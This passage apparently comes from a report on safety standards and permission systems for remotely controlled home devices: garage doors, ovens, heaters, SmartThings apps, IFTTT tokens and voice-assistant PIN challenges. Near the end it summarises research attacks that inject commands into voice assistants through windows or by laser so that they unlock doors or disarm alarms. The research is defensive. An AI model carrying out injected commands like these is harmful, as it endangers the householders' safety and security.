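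Neither method stops a faulty agent that keeps sending "on for 30 minutes". The heater also needs a maximum run time, such as two hours, counted from when heating begins and not reset by new commands. Once it reaches the limit, the heater should stay off until someone restarts it at the heater itself, so that the agent can't begin another two hours.

Switching off is a good fallback for a portable heater or an oven, but not for a home's central heating in winter. A thermostat should return to a schedule stored in the device, with a minimum temperature that keeps the pipes from freezing. If its clock is no longer reliable, it should hold a moderate temperature. A garden valve should close when its time runs out, but a main water valve that the agent closed because of a leak should not reopen on a timer.

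When the connection returns, the agent should check the device's actual state before it continues. Repeating "lock the door" does no harm if the door is already locked, but repeating "feed now" can give a pet a second meal. Petlibro warned that a feeding record marked "Unknown" did not necessarily mean the feeder had dispensed no food, and recommended checking the bowl or using a camera that did not depend on the company's cloud. Commands should also expire, because an "unlock" command held on a server during an outage could otherwise unlock the front door hours later, when nobody is waiting to come in.

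## Safety standards for operating ovens, heaters and garage doors remotely

### Garage doors

Automatic garage doors made remote operation a safety problem long before smart homes existed. A driver could press a transmitter and leave while the door was still closing, with a child underneath. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted 46 children aged 2 to 14 who had died under automatic garage doors between March 1982 and December 1990 (CPSC, 1991). By the end of 1992 the count was 54, according to CPSC's *Safety Commission Publishes Final Rules For Automatic Garage Door Openers* (1992).

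Minnesota passed a law on garage door openers in April 1990, and a federal law followed in November, according to *15 Years Ago* by DASMA, the industry's trade association. The federal law made part of UL 325 compulsory. UL 325 is a voluntary standard for powered doors and gates from the US testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes the compulsory part as 16 CFR 1211. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) explains that when UL revises its requirements on entrapment, the revision becomes federal law unless CPSC objects within 30 days.

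Garage door openers made from 1991 on had to have two protections, both of which act only after the door has touched someone. The opener had to reverse a closing door within two seconds of its touching a block two inches (5 cm) high on the floor. It usually detects the contact from a change in the motor's load or speed. As a backup, it had to reopen any door that had not closed fully within 30 seconds.

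From 1993, manufacturers of garage door openers had to add one of three further protections. Most openers now have the first, a photoelectric sensor that sends a beam across the doorway near the floor. If something blocks the beam, the closing door reverses without touching it. The second is a pressure-sensitive strip along the door's edge. The third is a wall button that somebody has to hold down until the door has closed. With this option, letting go reopens the door, and the transmitter in the car cannot close it.

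CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2015) requires that the switch or relay in the entrapment sensor circuit last at least 100,000 cycles and that its eventual failure stop the door from operating.

These protections left open whether a door could close with nobody nearby. Hetzel (2006), in *Installing "Unattended Operation" GDO Devices*, told an installer that UL and the trade association considered automatic closing devices noncompliant with UL 325. UL later added requirements that allow them. The industry calls such closing "unattended operation", and Matias (2020), writing for installers, applies the term to closing by smartphone and by timer. The rules therefore already covered doors that close when nobody has just given a command.

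Under the federal rule reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1211.14*, someone must first deliberately enable unattended closing of a garage door, for example with a switch on the opener. Before each unattended closing, a sound and a flashing light must warn anyone in the garage for at least five seconds. Pressing the wall button, a keypad or an ordinary remote cancels the closing during the warning and stops the door if it is already moving.

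If an obstruction makes the door reverse, the system may try once more. After a second failure, it must ignore unattended commands until somebody uses one of the ordinary controls. Without this limit, an agent that retries every failed command could keep lowering the door onto the obstruction.

Add-on controllers, which connect an older opener to the internet, must meet similar requirements. They must not interfere with the opener's own entrapment protection. If the siren or light is a separate unit, the controller must check that it works before moving the door. One-piece and swinging doors may not close unattended. CPSC added the section on add-on controllers in 2018. Its next update, *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2024), changed only details of the sensor requirements.

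The reversing mechanism is an interlock because it protects a child no matter who closes the door. The warning and the two-attempt limit form a permission tier because they apply only to unattended commands, even though the opener enforces them. Neither the interlock nor the permission tier protects against burglary. The warning normally comes before closing, so these rules do not stop an agent that an attacker has tricked into opening the garage.

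### Electric ranges in the United States

UL 858 is the US safety standard for household electric ranges, which combine an oven and a cooktop. Its Supplement SA covers ranges that accept commands over a network. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) sets out two revisions from 2017.

The supplement divides cooking into attended and unattended modes. Cooktops and open-door broiling normally need somebody watching, so the 2017 text barred remote operation of both. Baking, steaming and closed-door broiling can run remotely only after somebody has enabled remote operation at the range.

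An earlier version gave manufacturers two ways to do this. In the first, the user could program the oven from anywhere, but the oven cancelled the program unless somebody pressed a start button on the range within ten minutes. In the second, somebody shut the door and put the range into remote mode, and the user could then start the oven from elsewhere. If someone opened the door before heating began, the oven cancelled the remote operation, and somebody had to set it again at the range. The door switch served as a rough check that nobody had put anything in the oven since it was last made ready.

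The November 2017 revision appears to have removed both conditions. Intertek's notice shows the old and new wording together and reassigns the letters of the door-opening paragraphs to later ones, which indicates that the door-opening paragraphs were deleted. Under the new wording, once someone has enabled remote operation, the user may operate the appliance remotely again and again "regardless of door openings or local use of the appliance".

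Manufacturers can still choose to cancel remote operation when the door opens. If they do not, the instructions must include a warning that the range can allow remote operation at any time and that owners should not store flammable or temperature-sensitive items in the oven or on or near the cooktop. Unlike the door switch, the warning protects a family only if whoever puts a plastic tray in the oven has read and remembers it. Ranges already on the market had until September 2020 to comply with the revisions.

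UL 858 treats a control that responds to outside signals as an operating control, like a thermostat. If the same control also has a protective function, the laboratory must assess that function against the stricter requirements for protective controls. Communication must not disable a protective control or change its response. Intertek's notice also lists a ban on reordering the controls' responses so that a protective control has to act where an operating control normally would. Software that let an oven overheat and relied on the oven's cut-out to hold the temperature would break this rule.

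Self-cleaning has its own conditions because the oven gets so hot. Someone must select the cleaning cycle and set remote mode at the range, and the door must lock before the user can start the cycle remotely. To change or stop a baking program remotely, the user needs only the original permission.

#### Induction cooktops

Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023) describes an April 2022 revision that loosened the ban on operating cooktops remotely. The revision allows remote "closed-loop" cooking on induction cooktops, in which a sensor measures the temperature and the cooktop adjusts its power to hold a target.

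A person must turn on each of a range's cooking zones by hand, using a control that requires two separate steps. The user can then change the target temperature remotely, up to 600 °F (316 °C). The range must show either the active target temperature or that someone is operating it remotely. It must also reject remote operation of any zone whose own control is off, so an agent can adjust a zone that is already on but cannot turn one on.

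The sensor may sit in a pan or clip onto it, so the cooktop must also protect against a misplaced sensor. To test this, the laboratory puts the sensor off the zone it controls and sets the temperature to maximum. The cooktop must detect the missing feedback and shut off the zone within two minutes. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2024), a revision of August 2023 added tests with cooking oil for the pans, cameras and other sensors that manufacturers specify for remote cooking. These tests address the risk that someone forgets a pan of oil on the cooktop.

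The 2022 revision also allows users to turn a cooktop off remotely, much like Matter's off-only command. The range must confirm that it has received and carried out the command, because an owner who wrongly believes the cooktop is off has no reason to go home and check.

#### Software updates

Manufacturers can also update a range's software over the internet. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2025) describes requirements from April 2025 for remote updates of safety software. Existing products must meet these requirements by August 2028. All heating elements and other loads must be off during the update. The laboratory performs a test update, then checks that the protective functions still work. The requirements apply even if the update changes a cooking program and reinstalls the same safety software.

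The user must authorise remote updates, but may do so just once, for example when registering the range or downloading its app. An owner setting up a new oven could therefore authorise years of future changes to its safety software. The testing protects the owner from a faulty update much more than this consent does.

### The international rules

Many countries base their own appliance safety standards on the IEC's general one, IEC 60335-1. An amendment by the IEC (2006) added a definition of remote operation, which covers commands that somebody can give out of sight of the appliance. In the sixth edition, from 2020, three clauses set the main conditions:

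- Clause 22.49 requires the user to set how long the appliance will run before it starts. The exceptions are appliances that switch off at the end of a cycle or can run continuously without danger.
- Clause 22.50 gives the controls on the appliance priority over remote commands.
- Clause 22.51 requires somebody to set a control on the appliance for remote operation first, and the appliance must show that this setting is active. Appliances that are safe to operate remotely without these measures do not need them.

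Clause 22.49 therefore covers an agent that disconnects before it can send "off", but not one that keeps renewing the command to run.

The exceptions depend on what the appliance heats and how. UL Solutions' *Compliance Insights November 2025* (2025) describes a revision exempting appliances such as slow cookers and rice cookers from the assessment of remote operation, because they switch to keeping food warm after normal operation. For other appliances in that group, users must still set the remote function first.

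#### Annex U and network security

The sixth edition also added Annex U, which covers unauthorised access and transmission failures, according to the IEC's list of changes. UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U* explains that the annex applies when an appliance uses a public network to receive software or data that could affect its safety. It does not apply if the appliance would meet the safety requirements whatever its software did, or if the connection only reports information, such as an oven's temperature.

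Where Annex U applies, the appliance must give each user or device a unique identity, verify that identity and check that its holder is authorised. It must also use cryptography, though the annex does not list acceptable methods. Like Matter's access control list, these measures can stop a stranger who sends the oven a forged command, but not a hijacked agent with valid access.

#### The 2024 standard for ovens and hobs

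The sixth edition of the general standard works only together with a detailed standard based on it for each type of appliance. For stationary ovens and hobs (cooktops), that is the seventh edition of IEC 60335-2-6, which the IEC (2024) issued in August 2024, four years after the general standard. The European version was still a draft in early 2026, with publication planned for April 2027.

According to UL Solutions' *Compliance Insights October 2024* (2024), the new edition requires an oven to visibly indicate remote operation and requires someone at the oven to confirm the start of a high-temperature cleaning cycle.

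For induction hobs, the edition bars remote control but allows "remote automatic regulation", in which an app can start or change an automatic cooking process. The difference is who makes the final decision, and the IEC's definitions do not count a new target as remote operation if somebody must confirm it by hand at the hob. An agent could propose raising a pan from 80 to 120 °C, and the person at the hob would accept or ignore the proposal. This is stricter than UL 858, which lets the user change the target remotely once somebody has turned on the zone.

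### Portable heaters and air conditioners

An oven is fixed in place and its heat is contained in an insulated box, but a portable heater can be moved. Someone sending a remote command cannot tell whether the heater is in the middle of the room or under a drying towel.

Manuals for many portable heaters warn owners not to use them with a timer, a separate remote-control system or any other device that switches them on automatically, since a covered or badly placed heater could start a fire. A cooker manual on Manuals.online also rules out external timers and separate remote controls. Some portable heaters have built-in Wi-Fi, and the warning does not rule out controlling them through their own apps, because it covers only separate devices. The general clauses on duration, local priority and manual enabling apply to that control. A smart plug bypasses the protections in those clauses, because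 the heater receives only electricity and cannot detect a remote command.

Air conditioners carry less risk of fire, but Japan long restricted turning them on from outside the home. In 2012 Panasonic removed remote switch-on from a planned range of air conditioners because of the country's electrical safety rules. The economy ministry relaxed its interpretation of the rules in 2013.

Under the revised interpretation, controls at the air conditioner must take priority, and anyone near it must be able to disconnect it from the network easily. The user must be able to check the result of a command, a lost connection must not make the appliance dangerous, and the manufacturer must ship it with remote operation switched off. The requirements for local priority and for shipping with remote operation off closely resemble clauses 22.50 and 22.51. The disconnection requirement goes further than those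 clauses because it lets a person in the room end remote control altogether instead of countering one command at a time.

### An oven start in an empty house

Suppose a family is out from 8:00 until at least 18:30. At 16:00, an agent reads in their calendar that dinner is at 19:00 and tells the oven to start baking at 180 °C at 18:00. Whether the oven starts depends on the rules it was built to follow and on what someone did at the oven beforehand.

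| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UL 858, earlier version, start button | Somebody presses start at the range within ten minutes | Oven cancels the program at 16:10 |
| UL 858, earlier version, remote mode | Somebody set remote mode with the door shut, and it has stayed shut | Starts if both are true |
| UL 858 after November 2017 | Somebody has enabled remote operation at the range | Starts, even if that was months ago |
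| IEC clause 22.49 | The command includes a duration, or the oven ends the cycle itself | Starts with "for 45 minutes"; an open-ended command fails |
| IEC clause 22.50 | Nobody has overridden the command at the oven | Starts, since nobody is there |
| IEC clause 22.51 | Somebody has set the oven for remote operation | Starts only if they have |
| IEC Annex U | The sender has valid access | Starts |

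Under the current rules, the oven can start in the empty house once somebody has enabled remote operation and the command has a defined end. None of the conditions in the table requires anyone to be home at 18:00. Only the earlier version of UL 858 required somebody to be at the range after the agent had sent its program.

The agent could instead wait and send a plain "start now" command at 18:00, but the outcome would be the same under the current rules. If the family wanted to heat a pan on the cooktop, UL 858 would not allow the command at either time, because somebody has to turn on the zone by hand.

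These standards govern the appliance, and their requirements are the same whether a person or an agent sends the command. This is so even though a person who starts the oven from the office may remember leaving a pizza box in it, while an agent may have no information about the box. Any stricter treatment of agents has to come from the platform or the manufacturer.

Manufacturers can also impose stricter rules on everyone than the standards require. Home Connect's remote-start permission usually lapses after 24 hours. If somebody switched it on before leaving at 8:00, an agent could start a program that evening, but the same program would fail the next evening unless somebody had switched the permission on again at the oven.

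### The June ovens and accidental starts

In the summer of 2019, several owners of the June, a countertop oven that could be preheated remotely through an app, found that their ovens had heated up without their knowledge. One owner had left roast potatoes inside to cool. The oven came on at 1:20 a.m. and baked at 425 °F (218 °C) for four hours and 32 minutes, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Techdirt's *Rogue 'Smart' Ovens Again Highlight How Dumb Tech Is Often The Smarter*. Another owner's oven came on at about 2:30 a.m. and broiled at 400 °F (204 °C) for at least four hours, according to Yune's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night*.

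A third owner woke at 6:30 a.m. to a message that her oven had preheated, according to a Verge report reposted on CodeProject. None of the three reported a fire.

June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, attributed the incidents to owners accidentally tapping something in the app. In one case the company blamed the connection to Amazon's Alexa, according to Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize*. These explanations came from June, which had an interest in ruling out a software fault. But even if they are correct, one accidental tap could run an oven for most of the night.

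The Spoon's *June to Release Software Update to Prevent Accidental Oven Preheating* describes two changes that June planned. A September update would let owners switch off remote preheating, which would stay on by default. Clause 22.51, by contrast, requires remote operation to be unavailable until someone enables it at the appliance. The second change would use the door and camera sensors to turn off the heat if the oven stayed empty. Engadget's *June promises to fix smart ovens that are preheating accidentally* (2019) reports that this change was due in January 2020.

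That second change would not have helped the owner with the potatoes, because his oven was not empty. A preset duration, such as a 30-minute limit on preheating, would have switched his oven off at 1:50 a.m. instead of 5:52.

Ranges with ordinary knobs can also be turned on by accident. In August 2024 Samsung recalled about 1.1 million electric ranges in the United States because people and pets could turn the front-mounted knobs by brushing against them. Samsung had received more than 300 reports of this since 2013 and knew of about 250 fires. There were far fewer reports about the June oven, and none involved fires, but we can't tell which design was more likely to start by accident without knowing how many June ovens were in use.

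A bumped knob can turn on an open burner with a cardboard box on top of it, while the June heated a closed cavity. But a person or pet has to be in the kitchen to bump a knob, whereas an owner can start an oven from bed without noticing. Samsung offered free knob locks or covers, so that turning on a burner takes a second, deliberate action. Requiring users to enable remote operation at the oven adds the same safeguard for an app, but only if the permission expires. If it stays on for months, one mistaken tap or agent command is again enough to start the oven.

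## App permissions on smart-home platforms, 2014 to 2026

Appliance safety standards treat all remote commands alike, so the platform has to decide which software may send them. Before AI agents, this software was mostly small apps by outside developers, such as one that locked the doors at night or one that warned of low batteries. Platforms modelled their permissions on those of smartphones, where an app asks for access to the camera or contacts and the user agrees or refuses. As a result, many smart-home apps were overprivileged, meaning they held permissions they did not need for their tasks.

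### Capabilities on SmartThings

On Samsung's SmartThings, apps got access to devices through capabilities. A capability is a named group of device functions that a platform grants to an app as one permission. It could contain commands, which operate the device, and attributes, which report its state. The battery capability had one attribute, the battery level, and no commands. The lock capability had an attribute for whether the door was locked and two commands, lock and unlock.

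SmartThings grouped locking with unlocking because both control the state of the lock. This spared developers and users a separate decision about every command, but it also let an app designed only to lock the doors at night unlock them at any time.

During installation, the user chose which devices to share from a list of those that supported the capability the app had requested. The screen did not show what the app could do with them. Apple's HomeKit at the time gave an app access to either all of a home's devices or none.

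### The SmartThings study of 2016

*Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) measured how common overprivilege was among SmartThings apps. The researchers downloaded the source code of 499 of the 521 apps in the SmartThings store, along with 132 device handlers, the programs that translate between SmartThings and physical devices. Because the apps ran in SmartThings' own cloud, where outsiders could not easily monitor them, the researchers wrote a tool to list the commands and attributes used in each app's source code. They compared this list with what the app's permissions allowed.

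At least 276 apps (55%) had access to commands or attributes only because a capability they requested bundled them with something else. An app that only locks doors is one example.

The second, less visible cause was that once the user chose a device, the app received all of that device's capabilities, including those it had never requested. A battery monitor that asked for a lock's battery level could also unlock the door and change the entry codes. At least 213 apps (43%) received extra capabilities this way, and their developers could not prevent it. An app can be affected by both causes, so the percentages do not add up to a total.

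These figures measure what the apps could have done, and an overprivileged app is not necessarily malicious. But 68 apps already used functions they had not requested. For example, an app that woke people by slowly brightening the lights also changed the lights' colour. Stricter permissions would have broken such features, and Fernandes and colleagues warned that the problem would become harder to fix as the number of apps grew.

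The researchers showed the possible consequences in four demonstrations. In the first, they used a flaw in an existing app and a stolen access token (a string of characters that a service accepts instead of a password) to add a new entry code to a door lock. In the second, a fake battery-monitor app copied a lock's entry code while the owner was setting it. The third turned off a "vacation mode" that switches lights on and off to make an empty house look occupied. The fourth set off a siren with a false carbon monoxide reading.

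The first two demonstrations exploited overprivilege. Narrower permissions alone would not have prevented the last two, which needed no permissions because SmartThings did not check which program had reported an event.

The researchers surveyed 22 SmartThings users, without mentioning security, to find out whether anyone would install the fake battery monitor. Seventeen were interested in the app, and 20 would have let it monitor their door lock. Only three realised that it could send their entry codes to a remote server, although 12 of the participants had more than six years of professional programming experience. Six of the 22 said they had already had a security incident because of a faulty app. The survey was small and the choice hypothetical, so it cannot show how many people would install such an app at home.

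### Telling users what an app will do

One way to repair the permission system is to give users better information. *ContexIoT*, by Jia, Chen and colleagues, tests a system that asks the user for permission just before a sensitive action. The researchers built a test app that locks the door after a set time but also contains hidden code that unlocks it when a command arrives over the internet.

ContexIoT prompts the user to approve or deny an action, showing what triggered it and where the data came from, and saves the answer. It prompts again only if the app reaches an action by a different route through its code. If an app locks a door on a timer but also contains hidden code to unlock it, the user approves the timed locking once and gets a new prompt when the hidden code tries to unlock the door. ContexIoT rewrites apps automatically, so developers do not have to change anything.

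The researchers created 25 apps, each with a different kind of attack or vulnerability. They ran 22 in a simulator and checked the other three by hand, and ContexIoT distinguished the attack from the app's normal behaviour in every case. They also ran 283 apps from the store and triggered as many functions as they could. These apps averaged 3.5 prompts each over their lifetimes. The SmartThings users in the 2016 survey had about 15 apps each, so a similar household would see roughly 50 prompts in total.

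ContexIoT showed few enough prompts for people to read, but Jia and colleagues did not test whether people would read them. When they counted the prompts, the software approved every request automatically. The experiments therefore show that ContexIoT can detect an unexpected unlock command, but not that a busy owner would refuse it.

Prompts can also delay useful actions. ContexIoT added an average of 67.1 milliseconds to each action in the simulator, not counting the time a person takes to answer. The action waits for that answer, so the first time the app tries to lock the door at night, the door stays unlocked until somebody answers the prompt on their phone.

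*SmartAuth* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compares an app's description with its code and warns the user during installation if the code does something unexpected. For example, if an app promises to turn on the coffee machine when somebody takes a shower, but its code also unlocks the door, SmartAuth points out the unlocking.

Slides by Tian and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 100 people chose one app from each of five pairs of similar apps. In each pair, one app had unexpected privileges. The group that used SmartAuth was significantly more likely to avoid the overprivileged apps than the group that used the ordinary SmartThings screen. This is better evidence than ContexIoT has because it includes people's decisions, although participants were not choosing apps for their own homes.

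A manual check of SmartAuth's analysis found 3.9% false positives and no missed cases. The platform has to analyse each app once, which takes about ten seconds. Users can lose some functions if they block what SmartAuth flags. In a test that blocked all remote access, 3.3% of apps stopped working fully.

SmartAuth detects mismatches between an app's description and its code, but it doesn't assess whether the described behavior is dangerous. An app that openly promises to unlock the door for visitors would pass, even if the owner would regret installing it. A general-purpose AI agent is harder to check because a description such as "controls your home" would match any command.

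### Giving apps less access

If a platform offers only one permission for both locking and unlocking, better information does not help. Fernandes, Jung and Prakash pointed out that opposite commands often carry different risks. Turning on an oven at a random time can cause a fire, while turning it off may only leave food uncooked.

*Tyche*, by Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, used this difference to divide each device's functions into low, medium and high risk. An app requests a risk level for a device and gets access to every function up to that level. Locking a door is medium risk and unlocking it is high risk, so an app with medium-risk access can lock the door but not unlock it. The hidden unlock command in the earlier example would fail without prompting the user.

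To set the levels, three security experts rated 146 SmartThings functions. The researchers also recruited 400 people online and kept 210 after removing those who appeared to have answered at random. Some of them saw only a description of each function, while others also saw an example of misuse. The researchers then sorted each group's average ratings into three levels:

| Who rated the functions | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
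|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 58 | 26 |
| Users who saw a description | 19 | 45 | 82 |
| Users who also saw an example of misuse | 20 | 57 | 69 |

Rahmati and colleagues concluded that users' ratings closely matched those of the experts. The correlation, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.6 for users who saw only a description and 0.75 for those who also saw an example of misuse. The groups broadly agreed on which functions were riskier but disagreed about where high risk begins. The experts put 18% of the functions in the top level, while users who saw only a description put 56% there. Tyche's prototype asked for a second confirmation before granting high-risk access, so it would ask far more often if it used these users' ratings.

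The researchers converted three existing apps to the new system, and the apps' access to high-risk functions fell by 60% on average. An app that locked the doors lost the ability to unlock them, and one that sounded a siren when it detected smoke could no longer silence the siren. The third app, which turned off switches to save energy, kept the ability to turn them on. Both commands were high risk, since turning a switch on could start a space heater and turning it off could cut the power to a refrigerator or life-support equipment. Three apps are too few to predict the average reduction across an app store.

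Tyche adds little work for developers, who only have to label each permission request with a risk level. Users do not have to decide on every function separately. But the levels are fixed, so an app with permission to unlock the door for a cleaner at noon can also unlock it at midnight. ContexIoT could detect the difference if the app used a different part of its code at midnight.

#### Stolen access tokens

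Permissions inside SmartThings do not protect a home if someone steals the tokens that connect it to another service. This is a particular concern with trigger-action platforms such as IFTTT ("If This Then That"), which store access tokens for each user's devices and online accounts so they can run rules the user writes, like "if the smoke alarm sounds, turn off the oven". IFTTT had about 11 million users by 2018, so a successful attack on it could expose many homes.

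*Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017) tested what IFTTT's access tokens for 24 services allowed. The tokens for 18 services (75%) allowed more than IFTTT needed, including ten that controlled physical devices. One token let its holder replace the software on a small programmable controller, a function IFTTT did not offer. Users could rarely limit this access. Of 128 services whose consent screens the researchers examined, 122 required users to accept all the requested permissions or none.

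*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) presents a later design that limits each token to one rule. In the smoke alarm example, the token can only turn the oven off. The oven's online service also requires a digitally signed message proving that the alarm sounded recently. Someone who stole the token could therefore turn off the oven only after a real alarm, when the owner would want it off anyway.

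With ordinary tokens, users would have to approve a new request for every rule. In this design, they approve each service once, and an app on their phone then obtains the narrower tokens automatically. The extra checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and reduced throughput by 2.5%.

The main obstacle is getting manufacturers to adopt the design. The makers of the alarm and the oven must both change their code, although the researchers' software library reduces the change to a single line. The design also requires the user to write the rule in advance. An agent that decides for itself when to turn off the oven has no such rule, so permission systems for agents need another way to limit each action.

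### Permissions for different people

The repairs so far limit what an app can do, but several people usually share a home, and they should not all have the same control over it. He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, surveyed 425 people in the United States. Each participant considered one of 22 actions, such as seeing which lights are on, and decided whether a spouse, a teenager, a younger child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be allowed to do it always, sometimes or never.

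Participants' answers differed sharply between actions on the same device, especially for doors and voice assistants. Nearly all would always let their spouse do everything except delete activity logs. They would generally let other people control the lights and thermostat, but only while those people were at home.

Participants in a study by He and colleagues considered eight circumstances, including the time of day, the user's age and who else was at home. They wanted permissions to depend on factors including age and location. In an example from the paper, letting a babysitter unlock the front door from inside is much less risky than letting the babysitter create a permanent rule that unlocks it whenever someone rings the bell.

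An owner who can only grant or refuse access to the whole lock has no good option for a babysitter. Full access would let her create a permanent rule, and no access would stop her from using the system to open the door for a delivery. Separate permissions for each action solve this problem, because the owner can let her open the door without letting her create rules. They also solve the problem that Fernandes, Jung and Prakash found with apps, because the owner can let an app lock the door but not unlock it.

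Few products in the 2018 study offered this much choice. A Nest thermostat gave an additional user either full access or none. August's smart locks distinguished owners from guests, and HomeKit could limit people to viewing devices or to controlling them from inside the home. Kwikset's Kevo lock could restrict access to certain times.

More choice also means more work for the owner, who would have to make 132 decisions to set permissions for 22 actions and six people, even before adding conditions such as the time of day. He and colleagues therefore looked for answers on which most participants agreed, which platforms could use as default settings. Each action had only about 19 participants, so the survey is better for identifying broad patterns than for setting the exact default for each action. It also recorded what people said they wanted, which may differ from the settings they would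 choose and maintain.

Agents make it harder to enforce permissions that differ from person to person. If a babysitter asks the family's agent to unlock the door, the platform may receive only a command from an agent that is allowed to unlock it. The babysitter's own limits take effect only if the agent or the platform identifies her as the person who asked.

### What platforms adopted

SmartThings first responded by supervising apps more closely. In an April 2016 statement, which Fernandes, Jung and Prakash included in their paper, the company said a dedicated team was reviewing new and existing apps. It also said it was working to limit each app's access to what the app needed. A review can catch a fake battery monitor before anyone installs it, but it leaves the underlying permissions as broad as before.

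In late 2022, SmartThings began retiring the app system examined in the 2016 study. The newer system separates permission to read a device's state from permission to send it commands, so a battery monitor with only read access cannot unlock a door. But the lock capability still includes both locking and unlocking, which Tyche proposed separating. Read access also carries risk, since the fake battery monitor in the 2016 study stole an entry code just by reading what the lock reported.

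Google Home divides access by type of device, so a user can share the lights with an outside app without sharing the lock. One of the SmartThings researchers gave similar advice in The Conversation. He would accept remote access to his window shades and desk lamps, but was wary of it for door locks, fire alarms and ovens. This division is easy to understand and keeps most apps away from the most dangerous devices, but it does not separate permission to lock a door from permission to unlock it.

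Google also requires certification for outside apps that control sensitive devices such as locks. Certification can keep out an app with a hidden unlock command, but it cannot show whether the person pressing "unlock" in an approved app lives in the house.

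## PINs, phones and presence checks for unlocking and disarming

A smart-home app usually runs on a personal phone, which gives the platform some evidence of who is using it. A smart speaker provides much less, because it picks up any voice in range, including one from a guest, a television or somebody outside a window. Platforms therefore needed another way to check who was asking before unlocking a door or disarming an alarm.

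### What strangers could do by voice

According to *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020), early voice assistants were built on the assumption that anyone close enough to speak to them was a legitimate user, and that walls, locked doors and closed windows would keep everyone else out of range.

Researchers soon showed that this assumption was unsafe. *The Insecurity of Home Digital Voice Assistants* (2017) found that Alexa could accept malicious commands and pass them to smart-home devices. Sugawara and colleagues successfully issued commands from up to 110 metres away and through closed windows. They showed that an attacker could unlock front doors and open garage doors this way, because many products did not check who was speaking. Some products asked for a PIN but did not limit the number of guesses. The researchers warned the manufacturers before publishing, so the products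 may have changed since.

In *BarrierBypass*, Walker, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether an Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini would recognise the word "disarm" through a closed interior door, a double-glazed window or an interior wall. In the best conditions, both speakers recognised every command through the window and the wall, and through the door at up to two metres. At four metres from the door, they recognised 80%. These figures come from about ten attempts per setting, with a one-word command and the voice sample that worked best. They show that a closed door is poor protection, but they don't measure how often a burglar would succeed, since disarming an alarm normally also requires a code.

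A speaker could instead check for its owner's voice. Walker and colleagues note that assistants do not do this by default, and that recorded or synthetic speech can fool those that do. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, so a familiar voice is weak evidence of identity. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* describes software that unlocks a car only if Alexa recognises the user's voice with enough confidence and the user has met other conditions, such as setting up a personal PIN.

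### Google's verification exchange

Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes how a manufacturer can answer a command by asking for proof. If somebody tells Google Assistant to unlock the door, the exchange has four steps:

1. Assistant sends the unlock command to the manufacturer's service.
2. The service leaves the door locked and replies with the error "challengeNeeded" and the kind of proof it wants, in this case a PIN.
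3. Assistant asks the user for the code, aloud or on a screen, and sends the same command again with the code attached, such as 333444.
4. The service checks the code, unlocks the door and reports success.

If the code is wrong, the service sends another challenge and Assistant asks again. After too many failures, the service can return an error that directs the user to the manufacturer's app. The manufacturer sets this limit, which matters because someone with unlimited guesses will eventually find the code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so three guesses at a random code have a 0.03% chance of success.

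The second kind of challenge requires only a yes or no. The question can include details that the user left out. In one of Google's examples, a user asks to switch the air conditioner to heating, and Assistant asks whether to heat to 28 °C, so a user who expected 20 °C can say no.

Google does not recommend a plain "yes" as confirmation for security devices. Asking for a "yes" can catch a misheard command, but it doesn't show who is speaking, so a stranger at the window could say "unlock the door" and then confirm it.

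To get Google's certification, manufacturers must ask for a PIN before:

- unlocking a lock
- opening or closing a door, garage door, gate or window
- switching a camera on or off
- disarming an alarm
- restarting or updating a router, or changing its network settings.

Google requires the yes-or-no question only for temperature settings on air conditioners in Japan, where regulators long restricted switching them on remotely. It requires neither a PIN nor the question for ovens and heaters, although manufacturers can add either to any device. Google's compulsory PINs therefore protect mainly against intruders, and preventing fires depends on the appliance's own safeguards.

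Manufacturers can also make the challenge depend on the circumstances. In another of Google's examples, Assistant asks for proof before opening a door unless a keyfob with a short-range radio tag is near that door. This is a presence check, a test that an authorised person is nearby or holding a trusted device. It works well if the owner carries the keyfob, but if the keyfob hangs on a hook beside the door, a stranger shouting from outside can also pass the check.

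### Why disarming needs more than arming

Arming an alarm by mistake may set off a false alarm, but disarming it by mistake leaves the home unprotected, perhaps without anyone noticing until after a burglary. Google therefore accepts a "yes" for arming but requires a PIN for disarming. Alexa users must opt in to disarming by voice and choose a code before they can use the feature.

But an "arm" command can also reduce protection. Many alarms have an "away" mode that uses every sensor and a "night" mode that ignores indoor movement, so that people can walk to the bathroom. If a burglar could change the mode from "away" to "night" without a code, the indoor motion sensors would no longer detect anyone. Amazon's instructions to alarm makers prevent this by requiring them to reject any command that switches a system from "away" to another mode without disarming it first.

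If a window is open when somebody arms the alarm, Alexa can offer to arm it anyway and ignore that window's sensor. This is convenient for someone who sleeps with the window open, but it means the alarm does not cover that way in.

### Spoken PINs on Alexa

Alexa could lock doors before it could unlock them. The lock maker Schlage added voice unlocking in May 2018, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Alexa Voice Unlocking Skill Comes to Schlage Smart Locks* (2018). The feature is off by default. Consumer Reports explains that to turn it on, the owner has to enter their Amazon password again and choose a PIN, which they must then speak each time they unlock the door. After three wrong PINs, Alexa disables the feature until the owner turns it back on in the app. A stranger could therefore disable voice unlocking by giving three wrong PINs, but the door would stay locked.

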